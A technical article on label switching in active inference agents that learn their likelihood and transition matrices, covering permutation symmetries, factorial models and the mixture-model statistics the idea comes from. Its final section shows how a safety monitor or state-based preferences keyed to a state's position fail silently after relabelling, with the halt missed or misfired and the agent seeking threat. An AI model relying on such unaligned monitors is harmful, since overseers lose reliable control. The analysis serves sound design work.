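# Label switching and non-identifiability when active inference agents learn their likelihood and transition matrices

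## Hidden states, the A and B matrices, and how an agent learns them

Active inference is a framework from theoretical neuroscience that treats perception, learning and choosing actions as kinds of Bayesian inference, which means revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Researchers have mostly used it to model how people and animals decide under uncertainty, and some have applied it in control theory and reinforcement learning. An active inference agent is a program with a generative model, a set of probabilities for how conditions in the world change and what observations each condition produces. In the discrete version, the possible conditions and observations are finite in number, and time moves in steps.

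A designer writes those lists and usually gives each condition a name, such as "threat" or "safe". If the designer also fills in the probabilities, the names and the numbers agree, because the same person chose both. If the agent instead learns the probabilities from observations, they may not match the names, because the calculations use only each condition's position number. The name "threat" can end up attached to probabilities that describe safety, a mixture of the two, or something unrelated.

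### The model and its four arrays

The model is usually a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a decision process because the agent takes an action at each step, which can affect the next state. It is Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and the action. It is partially observable because the agent never observes the state directly, which is why the state is called hidden, and must infer it from observations whose probabilities depend on it. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) defines the model formally as finite sets of states, observations and actions, a last time step, a transition function from each state and action to a probability distribution over next states, and an emission function from each state to a probability distribution over observations.

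That paper applies the definition once to the environment and once to the agent's model of it. The two generally differ when the agent starts out, and they need not even have the same set of states. Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022), whose paper *pymdp* introduces a Python library for building such agents, point out that the environment need not be a POMDP, provided it accepts the agent's actions and returns observations that the model includes. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) note in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* that a model also usually has far fewer states than its environment. In a simulation, an experimenter can look up the true state and compare it with the model's. Outside a simulation, a model state such as "threat" may cover thousands of different situations and need not correspond to any single true state.

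By convention the model's probabilities sit in four arrays:

- A, the likelihood matrix, holds the probability of each observation given each hidden state. Entry $A_{ij}$ is the probability of observation $i$ in state $j$, so every state has its own column and every column sums to 1.
- B, the transition matrix, holds the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. Entry $B_{iju}$ is the probability of moving to state $i$ from state $j$ under action $u$, which makes B a stack of square matrices, one per action.
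- C holds the agent's preferences, usually over observations. The more probability C gives to an observation, the more the choice of actions leans towards bringing it about.
- D holds the agent's prior over the initial state, before any observation arrives.

For a hidden state, that is nearly all there is. State 1 is whatever produces the observations in column 1 of A, moves as column 1 of each B matrix has it, and starts with the first probability in D. No further entry holds the word "threat"; the designer keeps it in a comment in the code or on a list to one side. (*Active inference for action-unaware agents* also allows preferences over the states themselves, and then the preferences attach to position numbers too.)

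Published examples often give states everyday names. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, explain the arrays with an agent called Bob, who can observe whether he feels fed or hungry but not whether his stomach is full or empty. Larger models split the hidden state into state factors, each a variable with its own levels, and split observations into separate channels in the same way. In van Oostrum and colleagues' T-maze, one factor is the agent's location, with four levels, and the other is which arm holds the reward, with two. The location observation always matches the location state. The agent gets evidence about the reward factor only from a cue at one spot in the maze and from what it finds in the arms, so that factor's levels are much less firmly tied to observations.

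### Threat, safe, alarm, silence

A very small model keeps the arithmetic visible. It has two hidden states, threat and safe, and two observations, alarm and silence. The probability of an alarm is 0.8 under threat and 0.1 under safe. Each state persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9, whatever the agent does, so one B matrix is enough. The initial prior is 0.5 for each state. With threat first and safe second, and alarm above silence in A:

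$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose an alarm sounds at the first step. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior by its probability of producing an alarm, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for threat and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for safe, and then rescales the two to sum to 1. The agent's belief, which here means only a probability distribution that the program stores, is then 0.89 for threat and 0.11 for safe. If the first observation had been silence, the belief in threat would have been 0.18.

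At the second step, the agent first passes its belief through B, which lowers the belief in threat from 0.89 to 0.81 because states sometimes change. It then applies A to the new observation. A second alarm raises the belief in threat to 0.97, while silence lowers it to 0.49, almost back to its starting value. The calculation doesn't use the names "threat" and "safe", so calling the states 1 and 2 would give the same figures.

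### Learning by counting

So far the designer has supplied the agent's A and B. If the agent has to learn them, it needs to represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, usually with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. It has one positive parameter for each probability, and these parameters behave like running counts. The agent can estimate each probability by dividing its count by the column's total. Counts of 8 alarms and 2 silences in the threat column give an alarm probability of 0.8. Counts of 80 and 20 give the same estimate, but each new observation then changes it far less.

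Each column of A has its own Dirichlet distribution, and so does each column of B for every action. Champion and colleagues explain that the columns need separate distributions because each column must sum to 1, while a single Dirichlet over the whole matrix would make all the entries together sum to 1.

If the agent could see the state, learning would be plain counting. It would find the column for the current state and the row for the current observation, and add 1. It cannot see the state, so it spreads the 1 over the columns in proportion to its belief in each state. In symbols, with $a$ for the counts behind A,

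$$a \leftarrow a + \eta \, (o_\tau \otimes s_\tau)$$

where $o_\tau$ is a list with a 1 for the observation at time $\tau$ and 0 everywhere else, $s_\tau$ is the list of beliefs over states at that time, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the whole step (the default in the pymdp library is 1). The sign $\otimes$ stands for the outer product, a table in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of the first list times the $j$-th number of the second. For B the agent uses pairs of successive beliefs and changes only the matrix for the action $u$ that it actually took:

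$$b_u \leftarrow b_u + \eta \, (s_\tau \otimes s_{\tau-1})$$

The counts behind D, if the agent learns those as well, grow by its belief about the first state.

If the agent starts with counts of 8 and 2 in the threat column and 1 and 9 in the safe column, then when the first alarm sounds, the agent adds 0.89 to the alarm count under threat and 0.11 to the alarm count under safe. Its estimate of the alarm probability rises from 0.80 to 0.816 under threat and from 0.10 to 0.11 under safe.

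If the alarm was false, the agent still adds the same amounts, including 0.89 to the wrong column. It has no record of the true states, so it counts its own inferences instead. Those inferences depend on the A and B it held before the update, and they determine how A and B change. When the starting matrices are roughly right, this feedback tends to sharpen them. It can also preserve a wrong interpretation, or fail to separate two states that start out alike.

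The rule for B also wrongly multiplies two beliefs as though they were independent. After two alarms in a row, if the agent leaves each belief as it was at the time, it adds 0.11 to its count of transitions from safe to threat. An exact calculation, which accounts for states tending to persist, gives 0.013. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version of the rule, the agent first uses the second alarm to revise its belief about the first step. This lowers the figure to 0.03, still about twice the exact value.

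The rule for A is an approximation too. Van Oostrum and colleagues work out the exact updated belief about A after a single observation with a hidden cause. It is a weighted sum of Dirichlet distributions, one for each state that might have been the cause. Counting in fractions replaces that sum with a single Dirichlet. Heins and colleagues derive the fractional rule by minimising variational free energy, a measure of how far the agent's approximate beliefs lie from what its model and observations jointly imply. Van Oostrum and colleagues say they could not tell whether the claimed derivation holds, because the evidence in two standard texts looked incomplete to them. Their doubt is about the proof, and their own paper gives the same rule, which is also the one pymdp uses.

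An agent that learns in this way may also choose actions in order to learn. Heins and colleagues describe an extra term in the score for a course of action, which rewards actions that should give the agent information about A and B. The agent's current interpretation of the hidden states then affects which data it collects as well as which states it assigns them to.

### Identifiability and three ways to lose a name

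A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different probabilities for the observations, so that unlimited data would determine which values are right. Mixtures, which are populations made up of several hidden classes, need a looser definition because reordering the classes does not change the distribution of the observations. In *Mixture Densities, Maximum Likelihood and the EM Algorithm*, Redner and Walker (1984) count a family of mixtures as identifiable if two parameter settings that produce the same distribution can differ only in the order of the classes, leaving aside duplicate or empty classes. The equivalent term for hidden states is "identifiable up to permutation".

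Some models can't be identified even up to a swap of labels. Suppose a fresh, fair coin toss chose between threat and safe at each step. The agent could then learn only the overall alarm rate, 0.45, from its observations. Alarm probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 would fit perfectly, but so would 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.45 for both, and more observations would not distinguish between them.

Identifiability concerns what unlimited data could determine, so an identifiable model can still be hard to estimate from a real sample. For an identifiable model of two overlapping bell curves with equal spread and centres one standard deviation apart, Redner and Walker calculate that it would take about a million observations to bring the typical error in every estimate down to roughly 0.1, a sample size they call "horrendous".

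Identifiability is a property of a model. Even when a model is identifiable, a learning run can end with a label on the wrong hidden state. Three such outcomes are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

In label switching, the learned states match the true ones but are in a different order. The column the designer called "threat" ends up with an alarm probability of 0.1, and the column called "safe" ends up with 0.8.

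Blending occurs when a learned state's column mixes the observation patterns of two or more true states. For example, the threat column might settle at an alarm probability of 0.45, halfway between those of the two true states.

In substitution, a state factor named for one variable comes to track another variable or a combination of variables. For example, if strong wind can also set off the alarm, the factor named "threat" may come to distinguish windy hours from calm ones.

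Reordering the columns fully corrects label switching, but it doesn't fix a column that blends states or a factor that tracks the wind.

### Where the term comes from

The term "label switching" comes from the statistics of mixture models, and from the same 1984 review. Redner and Walker give the example of halibut, whose lengths at a given age follow a mixture of two bell curves, one for males and one for females. People cannot easily tell the sex of a halibut, so most measurements come without a label. Exchanging the two curves, along with their shares of the population, leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Redner and Walker called this exchange "label switching" and thought it mattered only to someone who wanted the figures for a particular class and not just the overall distribution. It became a more pressing problem once Bayesian statisticians began to fit mixtures by Markov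 chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that randomly sample plausible parameter values and average over the samples. With $k$ classes and a prior that treats them all alike, every good solution has $k!$ equally good versions, one for each ordering. Stephens (2000), in *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, warned that a sampler that moves among these versions changes the meaning of "class 1" as it goes, so the averages can be meaningless. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem*, showed the effect on measurements of 1,000 crabs. When they shuffled the labels in their sampler's output, the two classes had identical averages and each crab had a probability of about one half of belonging to either, although the data clearly pointed to two groups.

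In a plain mixture, each observation's class is an independent draw. Jasra and colleagues note that if each class instead depends on the previous one, the mixture becomes a hidden Markov model and label switching carries over. If actions also affect the transitions, the model is a POMDP. *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) still calls label switching a central challenge for mixtures and hidden Markov models.

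An active inference agent keeps a single set of counts and does not move through all the possible orderings of its states, so its labels need not visibly switch during a run. In this it resembles another sampler that Jasra and colleagues tried on artificial data with four classes, which visited only one of the 24 possible orderings in 150,000 steps and produced tidy-looking output. For an agent, label switching instead means a mismatch between a column and the name its designer gave it, which can occur even when the matrices look tidy. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) states that nobody can unambiguously estimate the parameters of "component 1" unless the label has some meaning of its own, such as "the group with the largest variance". "The state in which alarms are more likely" would be such a label, but "threat" would not be one until something ties it to the alarms.

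## Which relabellings leave the agent's predictions unchanged

Before learning starts, a designer can list the relabellings that no amount of observation would reveal. These depend on what the designer supplies, namely the model's structure, the arrays that stay fixed, and the starting counts for the arrays the agent will learn.

### Renumbering the whole model

Suppose the designer of the threat/safe model had put safe first and threat second. The columns of A would change places, and so would the entries of D and both the rows and the columns of B:

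$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.9 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the two state numbers leaves B and D unchanged, because the states are equally likely to persist and equally likely at the start. Two alarms in a row have probability 0.3005 under either numbering. This is the sum of the joint probabilities of the alarms and each of the four possible hidden paths: 0.288 for threat followed by threat, 0.004 for each of the two mixed paths, and 0.0045 for safe followed by safe. Renumbering changes the state numbers in each path but not these four probabilities.

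The argument is the same for any number of states $K$. Let $\sigma$ be a permutation, a rule that sends each old position $j$ to a new position $\sigma(j)$ without putting two states in the same place. The renumbered arrays are

$$A'_{i\,\sigma(j)} = A_{ij}, \qquad B'_{\sigma(i)\,\sigma(j)\,u} = B_{iju}, \qquad D'_{\sigma(j)} = D_j$$

Given the actions, the probability of a sequence of observations $o_1, \dots, o_T$ is a sum over all hidden paths:

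$$p(o_1,\dots,o_T \mid u_1,\dots,u_{T-1}) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_T} D_{s_1} A_{o_1 s_1} \prod_{\tau=2}^{T} B_{s_\tau s_{\tau-1} u_{\tau-1}} A_{o_\tau s_\tau}$$

The renumbering $\sigma$ pairs each path $s_1,\dots,s_T$ in the old model with exactly one path $\sigma(s_1),\dots,\sigma(s_T)$ in the new one. By the three definitions, every factor in the new path's product equals the corresponding factor in the old path's product. The two sums therefore contain the same terms and are equal. There are $K!$ such renumberings, which is 2 for two states, 24 for four and 40,320 for eight.

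*Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (2018) expresses the relabelling of the transition matrix with a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. In the notation used here, $B'_u = P B_u P^\top$, $A' = A P^\top$ and $D' = P D$. DePasquale Lab's programming tutorial, *Understanding Non-Identifiability in Hidden Markov Models*, checks this numerically on a three-state model with 400 observations and finds that the log-likelihood does not change. The tutorial then fits the model from five random starting points. Three runs give the same three average observations, about −2.48, −0.03 and 2.50, each in a different order. The other two give different averages, which would not match these in any order.

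The result also holds for an agent that is still learning. Such an agent's prediction averages over all the A, B and D that its Dirichlet counts allow. If the counts move together with the entries they belong to, every setting in that average has a renumbered counterpart with the same weight and the same predictions, so the average stays as it was. The counting rule keeps the two agents in step afterwards. Where the original agent holds the belief $s_\tau$, the renumbered one holds $P s_\tau$, and it adds the same fractions to the renumbered columns:

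$$a P^\top + \eta\,(o_\tau \otimes P s_\tau) = \big(a + \eta\,(o_\tau \otimes s_\tau)\big) P^\top$$

The same holds for the counts behind B and D. After a thousand updates, the two agents have the same counts in a different order. If C covers only observations, the two agents' scores for each action also match.

### Fixed parts that break the symmetry

Applying the same relabelling to every array and set of prior counts never changes the agent's predictions. Problems can arise when a designer fixes some arrays, attaches names to them, and lets the agent learn the rest, because only the learned arrays can then end up in a different order. Relabelling the learned arrays leaves the predictions unchanged if the same relabelling would leave every fixed array and every set of prior counts unchanged. The designer can check each permutation against this condition, and those that meet it are the symmetries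 of the learning problem.

Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, derives the $K!$ equally good solutions from the fact that relabelling all the parameters changes neither the probability of the data nor the prior. The designer controls only the prior. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* (2014), which models recordings of nerve cells, removes the ambiguity by numbering states in the order in which they first appear. State 1 is then whichever state appeared first, which may or may not be the one that represents threat.

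Suppose the designer knows B and that threats are short-lived, with the threat state persisting with probability 0.7 and the safe state with probability 0.9. In the long run, the threat state occurs at 25% of steps and alarms sound at 27.5% of steps. If the agent swapped the columns of A but kept B fixed, it would expect alarms at 62.5% of steps, and a modest record of alarms would be strong evidence against the swap.

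De Castro, Gassiat and Lacour (2015), in *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models*, state the general rule for models without actions. If the transition matrix is known and certain conditions hold (chiefly that no state's observation distribution is a weighted combination of the others'), the observations determine the columns of A up to the permutations of states that leave the transition matrix unchanged. If only the identity permutation does so, A is determined uniquely. With several actions, a relabelling has to leave the fixed B for every action unchanged, so one asymmetric matrix can be enough to fix the labels, provided the agent sometimes takes that action.

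A known B may also break only part of the symmetry, or none of it. In DePasquale Lab's model, each of the three states persists with probability 0.88 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.06. All six orderings of the states leave that matrix unchanged, so knowing it would not help determine which label belongs to which state. If the three states instead form a ring, where each persists with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves to the next, only the three rotations leave B unchanged. The other three orderings reverse the ring's direction.

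A fixed D of 0.2 for threat and 0.8 for safe also breaks the symmetry, but D affects only the first state of each run. If nothing else in the model is asymmetric, a run's observations can be at most four times (0.8/0.2) as probable under one labelling as under the other, however long the run lasts. Evidence for one labelling over the other therefore has to build up over many separate runs.

Unequal prior counts make one labelling more probable than the other. Suppose the agent starts with counts of 2 alarms and 1 silence under threat, and 1 alarm and 2 silences under safe, while B and D are symmetric. Under this prior, alarm probabilities of 0.8 for threat and 0.1 for safe are 36 times as likely as the reverse. Both settings give every sequence of observations the same probability, so an exact Bayesian calculation leaves the odds at 36 to 1 however many observations the agent makes. With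 stronger starting counts, 8 and 2 under threat and 1 and 9 under safe, the odds are about 78 billion to 1. A designer can use such counts deliberately to fix the names, but observations cannot show whether the designer's choice was right.

This does not cover blends of hidden states, which are not permutations. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) gives conditions under which three successive observations are enough to rule out such blends.

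### Searching larger models

Trying every permutation is easy for four states, but sixteen states have about 21 trillion orderings. Kim (2008), in *Exploiting Symmetries in POMDPs for Point-Based Algorithms*, instead represented the model as a graph and searched for ways to reorder its nodes that leave every link in place. No known method was guaranteed to be fast, but Kim found the symmetries quickly in practice because the graphs had few links. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, did the same for models with observable states, using an existing program called nauty. For a small model, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes checking a relabelling by hand, by writing the probabilities as tables, relabelling the headings, and seeing whether anything changes besides the order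 of the rows and columns.

When applied to state names, these searches must be limited to symmetries that relabel only hidden states, because the agent knows which action it took and which observation it received. In *MIRROR* (2026), a paper on robot data, a symmetry of a POMDP may relabel actions and observations as well as states. For example, a corridor that looks the same in a mirror has such a symmetry if "left" and "right" are swapped everywhere, including in the robot's commands and camera images.

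### Two factors, 24 relabellings

Splitting the hidden state into factors adds further, less obvious relabellings to the list. Suppose the hidden state has a threat factor (threat or safe) and a weather factor (windy or calm). Heins and colleagues explain that pymdp indexes A by every combination of factor levels, so A has four columns, one for each joint state. Each factor has its own B and D.

Suppose neither factor changes during a run, so each B is an identity matrix. Suppose also that D gives each level a probability of 0.5 and that all four columns of A start with the same counts. The four joint states are then equally likely at the start, never change into one another, and have the same prior counts. Reordering them changes none of this, so all $4! = 24$ relabellings leave the agent's predictions unchanged.

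We can group the relabellings by which two of the four true states get the name "threat". There are six possible pairs. The name covers two positions, one for each kind of weather, so each pair can fill them in either order. The two remaining states, which get the name "safe", can also go in either order, so each pair gives 2 × 2 = 4 relabellings.

| True states that land under the name "threat" | What the factor named "threat" tracks | Relabellings |
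|---|---|---|
| Threat in wind, threat in calm | Threat | 4 |
| Safe in wind, safe in calm | Threat, reversed | 4 |
| Threat in wind, safe in wind | Weather | 4 |
| Threat in calm, safe in calm | Weather, reversed | 4 |
| Threat in wind, safe in calm | Agreement | 4 |
| Threat in calm, safe in wind | Agreement, reversed | 4 |

In 8 of the 24 relabellings, the factor named "threat" tracks threat, and in 4 of those it has the right sign. In another 8 it tracks the weather, and in the remaining 8 it tracks whether threat and weather agree. They agree when threat occurs with windy weather or safe occurs with calm.

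Of the four relabellings in the top row, one gives both factors their proper meaning. Another swaps windy and calm throughout. The remaining two swap them only under threat or only under safe, so the factor named "weather" tracks whether the two original factors agree. Both names are therefore right in only 1 of the 24 relabellings, but an agent with any of the other 23 predicts its observations exactly as well.

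Substitution can thus be an exact symmetry of the model. Swapping the two levels of the "threat" factor corrects only the reversed case, and the other cases require reordering the joint states. Three binary factors give eight joint states, which can be relabelled in 40,320 ways. Only 1 in 70 of these relabellings assigns the name "threat" to the correct four states.

Statisticians in educational testing face a similar problem when they use test answers to infer which skills a pupil has mastered. For models with several yes-or-no skills, *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) gives conditions under which the answers determine everything except the labels of the classes, where each class is a combination of mastered and unmastered skills. Two skills give four classes, which can be labelled in 24 ways. Stronger assumptions about how skills produce answers leave fewer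 possibilities. *Scalable Bayesian Approach for the DINA Q-matrix Estimation* (2021) treats a model in which a pupil needs every skill that a question calls for. In that model, the learned table of which skills each question requires is ambiguous only in the order of the skills, which leaves two possibilities for two skills. *A Restricted Latent Class Hidden Markov Model for Polytomous Responses* (2025) proves a comparable result for skills that change over time.

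### What shortens the list

An agent's designer can shorten the list in similar ways. The counts below are for two binary factors, with a uniform D and symmetric starting counts unless otherwise noted.

| Features of the model | Relabellings left | What the factor named "threat" can track |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors static | 24 | Threat, weather or agreement |
| Threat static, weather flips with probability 0.3, B learned | 16 | Threat, weather or agreement |
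| Flips with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, B learned | 8 | Threat or weather |
| Same flips, B learned, one action moves only the threat factor | 4 | Threat, possibly reversed |
| Same flips, B known | 4 | Threat, possibly reversed |
| Both static, alarm depends only on the threat factor and a wind gauge only on the weather factor | 4 | Threat, possibly reversed |
| Both static, known D of 0.2 for threat and 0.8 for safe | 4 | Threat |
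| Both static, except that a known action clears threats | 2 | Threat |

**Independent flips.** *Learning Overcomplete HMMs* (2017) describes factorial hidden Markov models, in which each part of the hidden state evolves independently of the others. An agent with a separate B for each factor makes the same assumption. Suppose that at each step threat flips to its other level with probability 0.1 and weather, independently, with probability 0.3. Agreement between them flips when exactly one of them does, which has probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34. Threat and agreement do not flip independently. They flip together when threat flips and weather doesn't, which has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, whereas independence would give 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.034.

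No pair of separate B matrices can reproduce that link, and the same calculation rules out weather paired with agreement (0.27 against 0.102). Together these exclude the 16 relabellings in which either factor tracks agreement. The remaining 8 come from two choices of which factor tracks threat, times two signs for each factor. If the designer also supplies B, the factor that flips with probability 0.1 must be threat and the one that flips with probability 0.3 must be weather, leaving only the 4 choices of sign. If the known B also gives threats a higher probability of ending than of beginning, the sign of the threat factor is fixed too, leaving 2 relabellings.

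A signal-separation theorem in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* (Yeredor, 2010) shows when this argument holds. It concerns independent binary variables mixed by "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. Provided each variable sometimes takes each value, the mixing can be undone, except for the order of the variables, exactly when none of them takes each value with probability 0.5. Flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 meet that condition. If the weather flipped with probability 0.5, agreement would flip independently of threat, and 16 relabellings would leave the agent's predictions unchanged with B learned.

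The theorem does not cover static factors, because a variable that never flips takes only one value. If threat is static and the weather changes, agreement between the two flips exactly when the weather does, so the "weather" factor can track either the weather or the agreement. Change in one factor is therefore not enough to fix the meaning of both names. This combination is a natural one to build, with a threat that is present or absent for a whole episode while the weather changes.

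An action that changes only one of two factors rules out swapping them, because one learned factor has to respond to the action and the other must not. In a related argument for continuous hidden variables, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) concludes that an action targeting a single variable identifies that variable under the paper's assumptions.

With two-level factors, the relabellings that leave predictions unchanged also depend on what the action does. Suppose only the agent's action changes the state, by flipping the threat factor at random. Whether threat and weather agree then flips whenever threat does, so 8 relabellings leave the predictions unchanged, and in half of them the factor named "threat" tracks agreement. If the action instead turns threat into safe, its effect on agreement depends on the weather, which separate B matrices cannot express.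 When B for that action is known, it also determines which level is "safe", and the only remaining ambiguity is which weather level is which.

These counts assume exact probabilities. When there are several factors, pymdp usually approximates by keeping a separate belief for each and treating them as independent. Such beliefs can represent certainty about the threat, but they can't represent certainty that threat and wind agree when the agent is uncertain about each. A factor that tracked whether they agree could represent that certainty. The approximation can therefore favour some of the 24 labellings over others for reasons unrelated to which names are correct, but it treats alike the 8 relabellings that only exchange the factors or their levels.

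Fixing one array can be enough to leave a single labelling, as in a model from *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026). The agent sees three balls, one at a time, and has to discover which colour counts as the correct choice. Three state factors hold the colours of the left, centre and right balls, with three levels each and identity transitions, so there are 27 combinations of colours. If the agent also had to learn what it sees when it looks at each ball, starting from equal counts and a uniform D, there would be $27!$ equivalent labellings, or about $10^{28}$. But in the simulation the agent has already learned everything except the feedback for each choice. Only one labelling is possible because looking left is already known to show the left ball's colour, and likewise for the other two.

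The rest of the simulation relies on that labelling. Friston and colleagues narrow $2^{432}$ conceivable feedback rules to 81 candidates by assuming that the correct choice always matches the colour of one of the balls and that one ball's colour determines which ball to match. Those candidates make sense only if "red" means the same colour in all three ball factors and in the agent's choice.

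## What depends on a state's name and fails when it moves

Relabelling an agent's states leaves its predictions of observations exactly as good as before. It does harm when a safety rule, a table of rewards, an operator's display or anything else outside the relabelled arrays refers to a state by its position.

### A monitor that halts at the wrong time

Suppose a designer adds a monitor to the threat/safe agent. The monitor reads the agent's belief in state 1, labelled "threat" on the designer's list, and halts the agent when that belief exceeds 0.9. In the correctly labelled model, one alarm brings the belief to 0.889, just under the threshold. A second alarm brings it to 0.972, and the monitor halts the agent.

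Now suppose the agent has learned the same probabilities with the two states in the opposite order, so that position 1 holds the state in which alarms have probability 0.1. After the same two alarms, the belief in position 1 is 0.028, and the agent keeps running. After two silences in a row, the belief is 0.933, and the monitor halts the agent although nothing is wrong.

Comparing the agent's forecasts with its observations would not reveal the fault. After two alarms, the correctly labelled agent predicts the third observation by passing its belief through B, which gives 0.877 for threat and 0.123 for safe. The probability of another alarm is then 0.877 × 0.8 + 0.123 × 0.1 = 0.714. The swapped agent adds the same two products in the opposite order and also gets 0.714.

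More evidence makes the monitor's error larger. During a long run of alarms, the belief in threat settles at 0.984 in the correct model and at 0.016 in the swapped one.

The monitor can also fail without being exactly reversed. In the model with static threat and weather factors, this can happen when the monitor adds up the beliefs in the two joint states named "threat". Of the 24 relabellings that leave predictions unchanged, the monitor works in the 4 that put both true threat states under that name. In another 4, the factor tracks the weather, and the monitor halts the agent in wind, whether or not there is a threat. This fault may be harder to notice than a reversal because, if wind can set off the alarm, many of the mistaken halts will come with an alarm and look justified.

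### Which uses survive a relabelling

A designer can test any use of the agent's beliefs by renumbering the states throughout the model and checking whether the result changes. Predicted observations don't change, because A, B and the beliefs are all renumbered together.

A monitor's weights stay in the same positions when the states are relabelled. The monitor computes $w^\top s$, where $s$ is the list of beliefs and $w$ is a fixed list of weights, one for each position. After a relabelling with permutation matrix $P$, it computes $w^\top P s$, which equals the old value for every possible belief only if the permutation leaves $w$ unchanged. In the two-state model the weights are 1 and 0, so a swap changes the result. In the two-factor model they are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so reordering the first two states or the last two has no effect, and 4 relabellings leave the result unchanged.

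| Use of the agent's beliefs | Does it survive a full relabelling? |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next observation | Yes |
| Estimating whether the state has changed | Yes |
| Planning with preferences over observations | Yes |
| Planning with preferences or supplied rewards over states | No |
| Applying a rule keyed to a state's position | No |
| Explaining a decision by a state's name | No |
| Sending beliefs to another agent | Only if the receiver's reading of them fits the new order |

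Statisticians make the same distinction for mixture models. *5.5 Inferences supported by mixtures*, a section of the user's guide to the statistical programming language Stan, gives two examples of results that label switching cannot affect: the probability of a new observation and the probability that two observations came from the same component. *Fast sampling and model selection for Bayesian mixture models* (2025) recommends similar quantities, including how often two observations share a component.

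For an agent, the second example corresponds to asking whether the state has changed. After two alarms, the probability that the same state produced both is 0.973 under either numbering. A monitor that halted the agent when the state had probably changed would therefore work whatever the labels, but it would halt the agent when a threat ended as well as when one began.

Stan's guide also gives the stricter rule that inferences in such models are sound only if label switching does not change them. *Introduction to finite mixtures* argues that reordering should not count as a failure of identifiability, since the components' numbers only pair each component's parameters with its weight. That is reasonable for a mixture on its own, but in an agent with a monitor, the numbers also pair each learned state with a rule that somebody wrote in advance. The same chapter warns that even when the true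 groups have meaningful numbers, the numbers in the estimated model do not automatically take on that meaning.

### An agent that prefers "safe" and seeks threat

Preferences over states fail in the same way as the monitor, and the agent then acts on the error. Suppose the threat/safe agent can retreat or advance. Retreating leads to the safe state with probability 0.9, and advancing leads to the threat state with probability 0.9, whatever the current state. The designer sets the preferences to 0.9 for the state called "safe" and 0.1 for the one called "threat".

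One way to score an action, which *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) describes, combines two quantities. The first is how well the predicted states match the preferences, and the second is how much the agent expects to learn. A cross-entropy measures the match:

$$-\sum_j q_j \ln c_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the predicted probability of state $j$ and $c_j$ is the preference for it. Lower scores mean a better match. With correct labels, retreating scores 0.33 and advancing scores 2.08, so the agent retreats. The expected information does not depend on the labels, and its values, 0.11 for retreating and 0.10 for advancing, are too close to affect the choice.

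Now suppose the agent has learned A and both B matrices accurately, but with the states in the opposite order. The position called "safe" now holds the true threat state, where alarms are frequent, and advancing leads there with probability 0.9. The agent advances because advancing has the lower score, 0.33 compared with 2.08 for retreating.

Experience does not correct this, because the agent expects an alarm at 73% of steps after advancing and alarms sound at that rate. Further learning only strengthens its confidence in columns that were already accurate.

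If the designer had instead assigned a preference of 0.9 to silence and 0.1 to alarm, retreating would score 0.48 and advancing 1.71 under either numbering, so both agents would retreat. Defining preferences over observations in this way is standard in pymdp. Heins and colleagues give the example of an agent that strongly prefers to observe a body temperature of 37 degrees. The agent does not have to learn what that reading means.

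Preferences over observations also have a drawback, because an agent could satisfy a preference for silence by disconnecting the alarm instead of retreating. A designer who cares about the threat itself therefore has a reason to write preferences over states, and some researchers do. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* calls this convenient when parts of the environment's state space are known and represented in the transition model. The designer cannot assume that this condition holds when the agent has to learn the transition model.

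*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) uses states as goals in a stronger way, through a method called inductive planning. The agent rules out in advance any path inconsistent with its intended states, which lets it pursue distant goals with little computation. According to the paper, the method assumes precise priors over both the transitions and the intended states. If the label on an intended state moved, the agent could rule out the paths to the state the designer intended.

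In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), agents have preferences over states and update their learned observation and transition maps at regular intervals. The preferences still apply to the intended states as long as something else in the model, such as a fixed array or an unmistakable observation, keeps each state's label from changing.

### Rewards and settings supplied from outside

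The same difficulty arises in general work on POMDPs. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, prove that under certain conditions enough data will recover a model's arrays up to a permutation of the hidden states. In discussing limitations, they note that if the states have meaningful labels and someone supplies a known reward table tied to those labels, the learned arrays must first be aligned with the labels.

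They suggest doing this with signatures, such as a distinctive sensor pattern or a characteristic way of moving between states. The signatures can be approximate as long as they differ enough between states.

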